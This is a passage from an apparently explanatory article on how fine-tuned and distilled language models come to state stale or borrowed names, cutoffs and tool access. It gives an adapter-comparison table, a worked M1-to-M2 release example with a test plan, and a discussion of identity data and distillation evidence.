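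$$h=W_0x+B\begin{bmatrix}A_1N_1(W_0x)\\A_2N_2(\Delta h)\end{bmatrix},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ rescale their inputs. It can therefore use the change directly, but only if the fine-tuning is in a separate module such as LoRA.

The table shows how often each method got the direction of change right for fine-tuned models that weren't used in its training. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

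| Method | Qwen3, familiar categories | Gemma 3, familiar categories | Qwen3, new categories | Gemma 3, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Usual adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

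Without an adapter, the models scored below the one-third expected from random guessing among the three answers. The new adapter was the best method in every column, but for Gemma in new categories it beat a constant answer by less than one percentage point. For fine-tuned models that had been in the training set, the probe did slightly better than the new adapter on average in new categories. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these scores alone don't show a clear practical advantage for adapters. Unlike the probe, though, an adapter can produce a description that gives a tester something specific to check.

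A developer can also remove the adapter after the interview, which leaves the released model as it was. This avoids the problem Blandfort and Pawar found, where training models on their own records changed the behaviour the models were supposed to predict. The three studies tested habits, topics and news stories, not names or cutoffs. No such adapter could detect from the weights whether someone has connected a search tool.

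### One release, from M1 to M2

Suppose a company has a model, M1, whose training text ends in June 2025. The company fine-tunes M1 on 100,000 answers from Teacher, another company's model, which has a cutoff of January 2026 and no search tool. It releases the result as M2, with a search tool that M1 never had.

If the company does nothing else, M2 could give its name as M1, which would be stale, or as Teacher, which would be borrowed. It could also give Teacher's cutoff as its own, which would be borrowed too. The claim "I can't search the web" would be stale if M2 learned it from M1's old dialogues and borrowed if M2 learned it from Teacher's answers.

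The company should first remove the answers in which Teacher describes itself and any old dialogues in which M1 denies having search. It can then write identity data for M2 in every language it supports, including some examples that take the name and tools from the system prompt. Finally, it can set up the prompt so that software fills in these details. The table lists the facts M2 should get right and how to test M2 on them.

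| Fact | True value | Source M2 should use | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | M2 | System prompt, with identity data as a fallback | Ask in every supported language, with and without the prompt, and count "M1" and "Teacher" separately |
| Maker | The company | Identity data | Suggest Teacher's maker, then an invented company |
| Origin | Fine-tuned from M1, partly on Teacher's answers | Identity data | Ask about M1 and Teacher, then about a model the company didn't use |
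| Cutoff | June 2025, with some later facts from Teacher | System prompt | Compare the answer with the training records, and ask dated questions about events up to January 2026 |
| Today's date | Whatever the clock shows | System prompt, filled in by software | Change the date and check both the answer and the years in M2's searches |
| Search | Available while connected | Current list of tools | Ask with the tool connected, then disconnected |
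| Past searches | Whatever M2 has done in this chat | Record of tool calls | Compare M2's account with the record |
| Host | Depends on the customer | System prompt | Name a host, then remove the name; M2 should then say it doesn't know |
| Refusals and other habits | Whatever the company measures | Published test results | Repeat M1's tests on M2, and use an adapter to look for changes the tests might miss |

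The company should run the name tests without a system prompt because some API customers won't write one. It also has to repeat them with the real system prompt, since a mistake in that prompt could make a correctly trained model give the wrong name. When it tests different languages and wordings, it should keep some of the questions out of the identity data, because otherwise M2 could pass by memorizing the answers to them.

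Rare errors take many questions to find. The larger survey of model names asked for 40 answers in each language. Even if all 40 were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, the company would need about 300 answers in each language, all correct and preferably to many different questions.

For the search tool, the share of correct answers can be misleading. The company should measure how much the answer changes:

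$$d=P(\text{M2 claims search}\mid\text{connected})-P(\text{M2 claims search}\mid\text{disconnected}).$$

A model that always claims to have search is right every time it is tested with the tool connected, but its $d$ is 0 because it makes the same claim without the tool. If M2 claims search in 95 per cent of answers with the tool and 5 per cent without it, $d$ is the difference between the two rates, 0.9. The same test works for the host's name or the date, because an operator can change those without retraining the model.

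### Is a correct name enough?

Identity data can teach a model to give the right name without making its answer depend on which system it is. If someone else fine-tuned M2 and released it as N1, the new model would probably still call itself M2.

Most users only need the name a model gives to be correct. A customer can use "M2" to report a fault or find the manual, however the model came to say it. A street sign can't detect the name of its street either, but it's reliable if the council replaces it whenever the name changes. A developer can likewise keep names correct by writing new identity data for each release and refusing to publish a model that fails the test.

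This argument is weaker for downloadable models, because the original developer doesn't control what other people release. It fails for tools, dates and hosts, which can change after training ends, so the model has to learn to get them from its prompt or a look-up. Training can teach this, at least for the answer itself. OLMo 2, for example, learned to repeat the year given in its prompt.

The other objection is that identity data remove evidence of where the training data came from. If Kimi K3 had never called itself Claude, fewer people would have asked how Moonshot trained it. A developer that wanted to hide its use of another company's model would have good reason to train away the borrowed name.

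A borrowed name is not dependable evidence of distillation. Leaving the wrong name in place would mislead users to help a few investigators, who have better evidence, such as account records.

Identity data can even make a model's origin easier to find, as Marin's disclosures about DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM show. But such statements are only as reliable as the developer who wrote them, and other models can copy them. If another company trained a student model on the Marin model's answers, the student might claim to have learned from DeepSeek even if its developers had never used DeepSeek's output directly. Developers should therefore publish the same information outside the model, preferably with the data, so that investigators can check it without asking the model.
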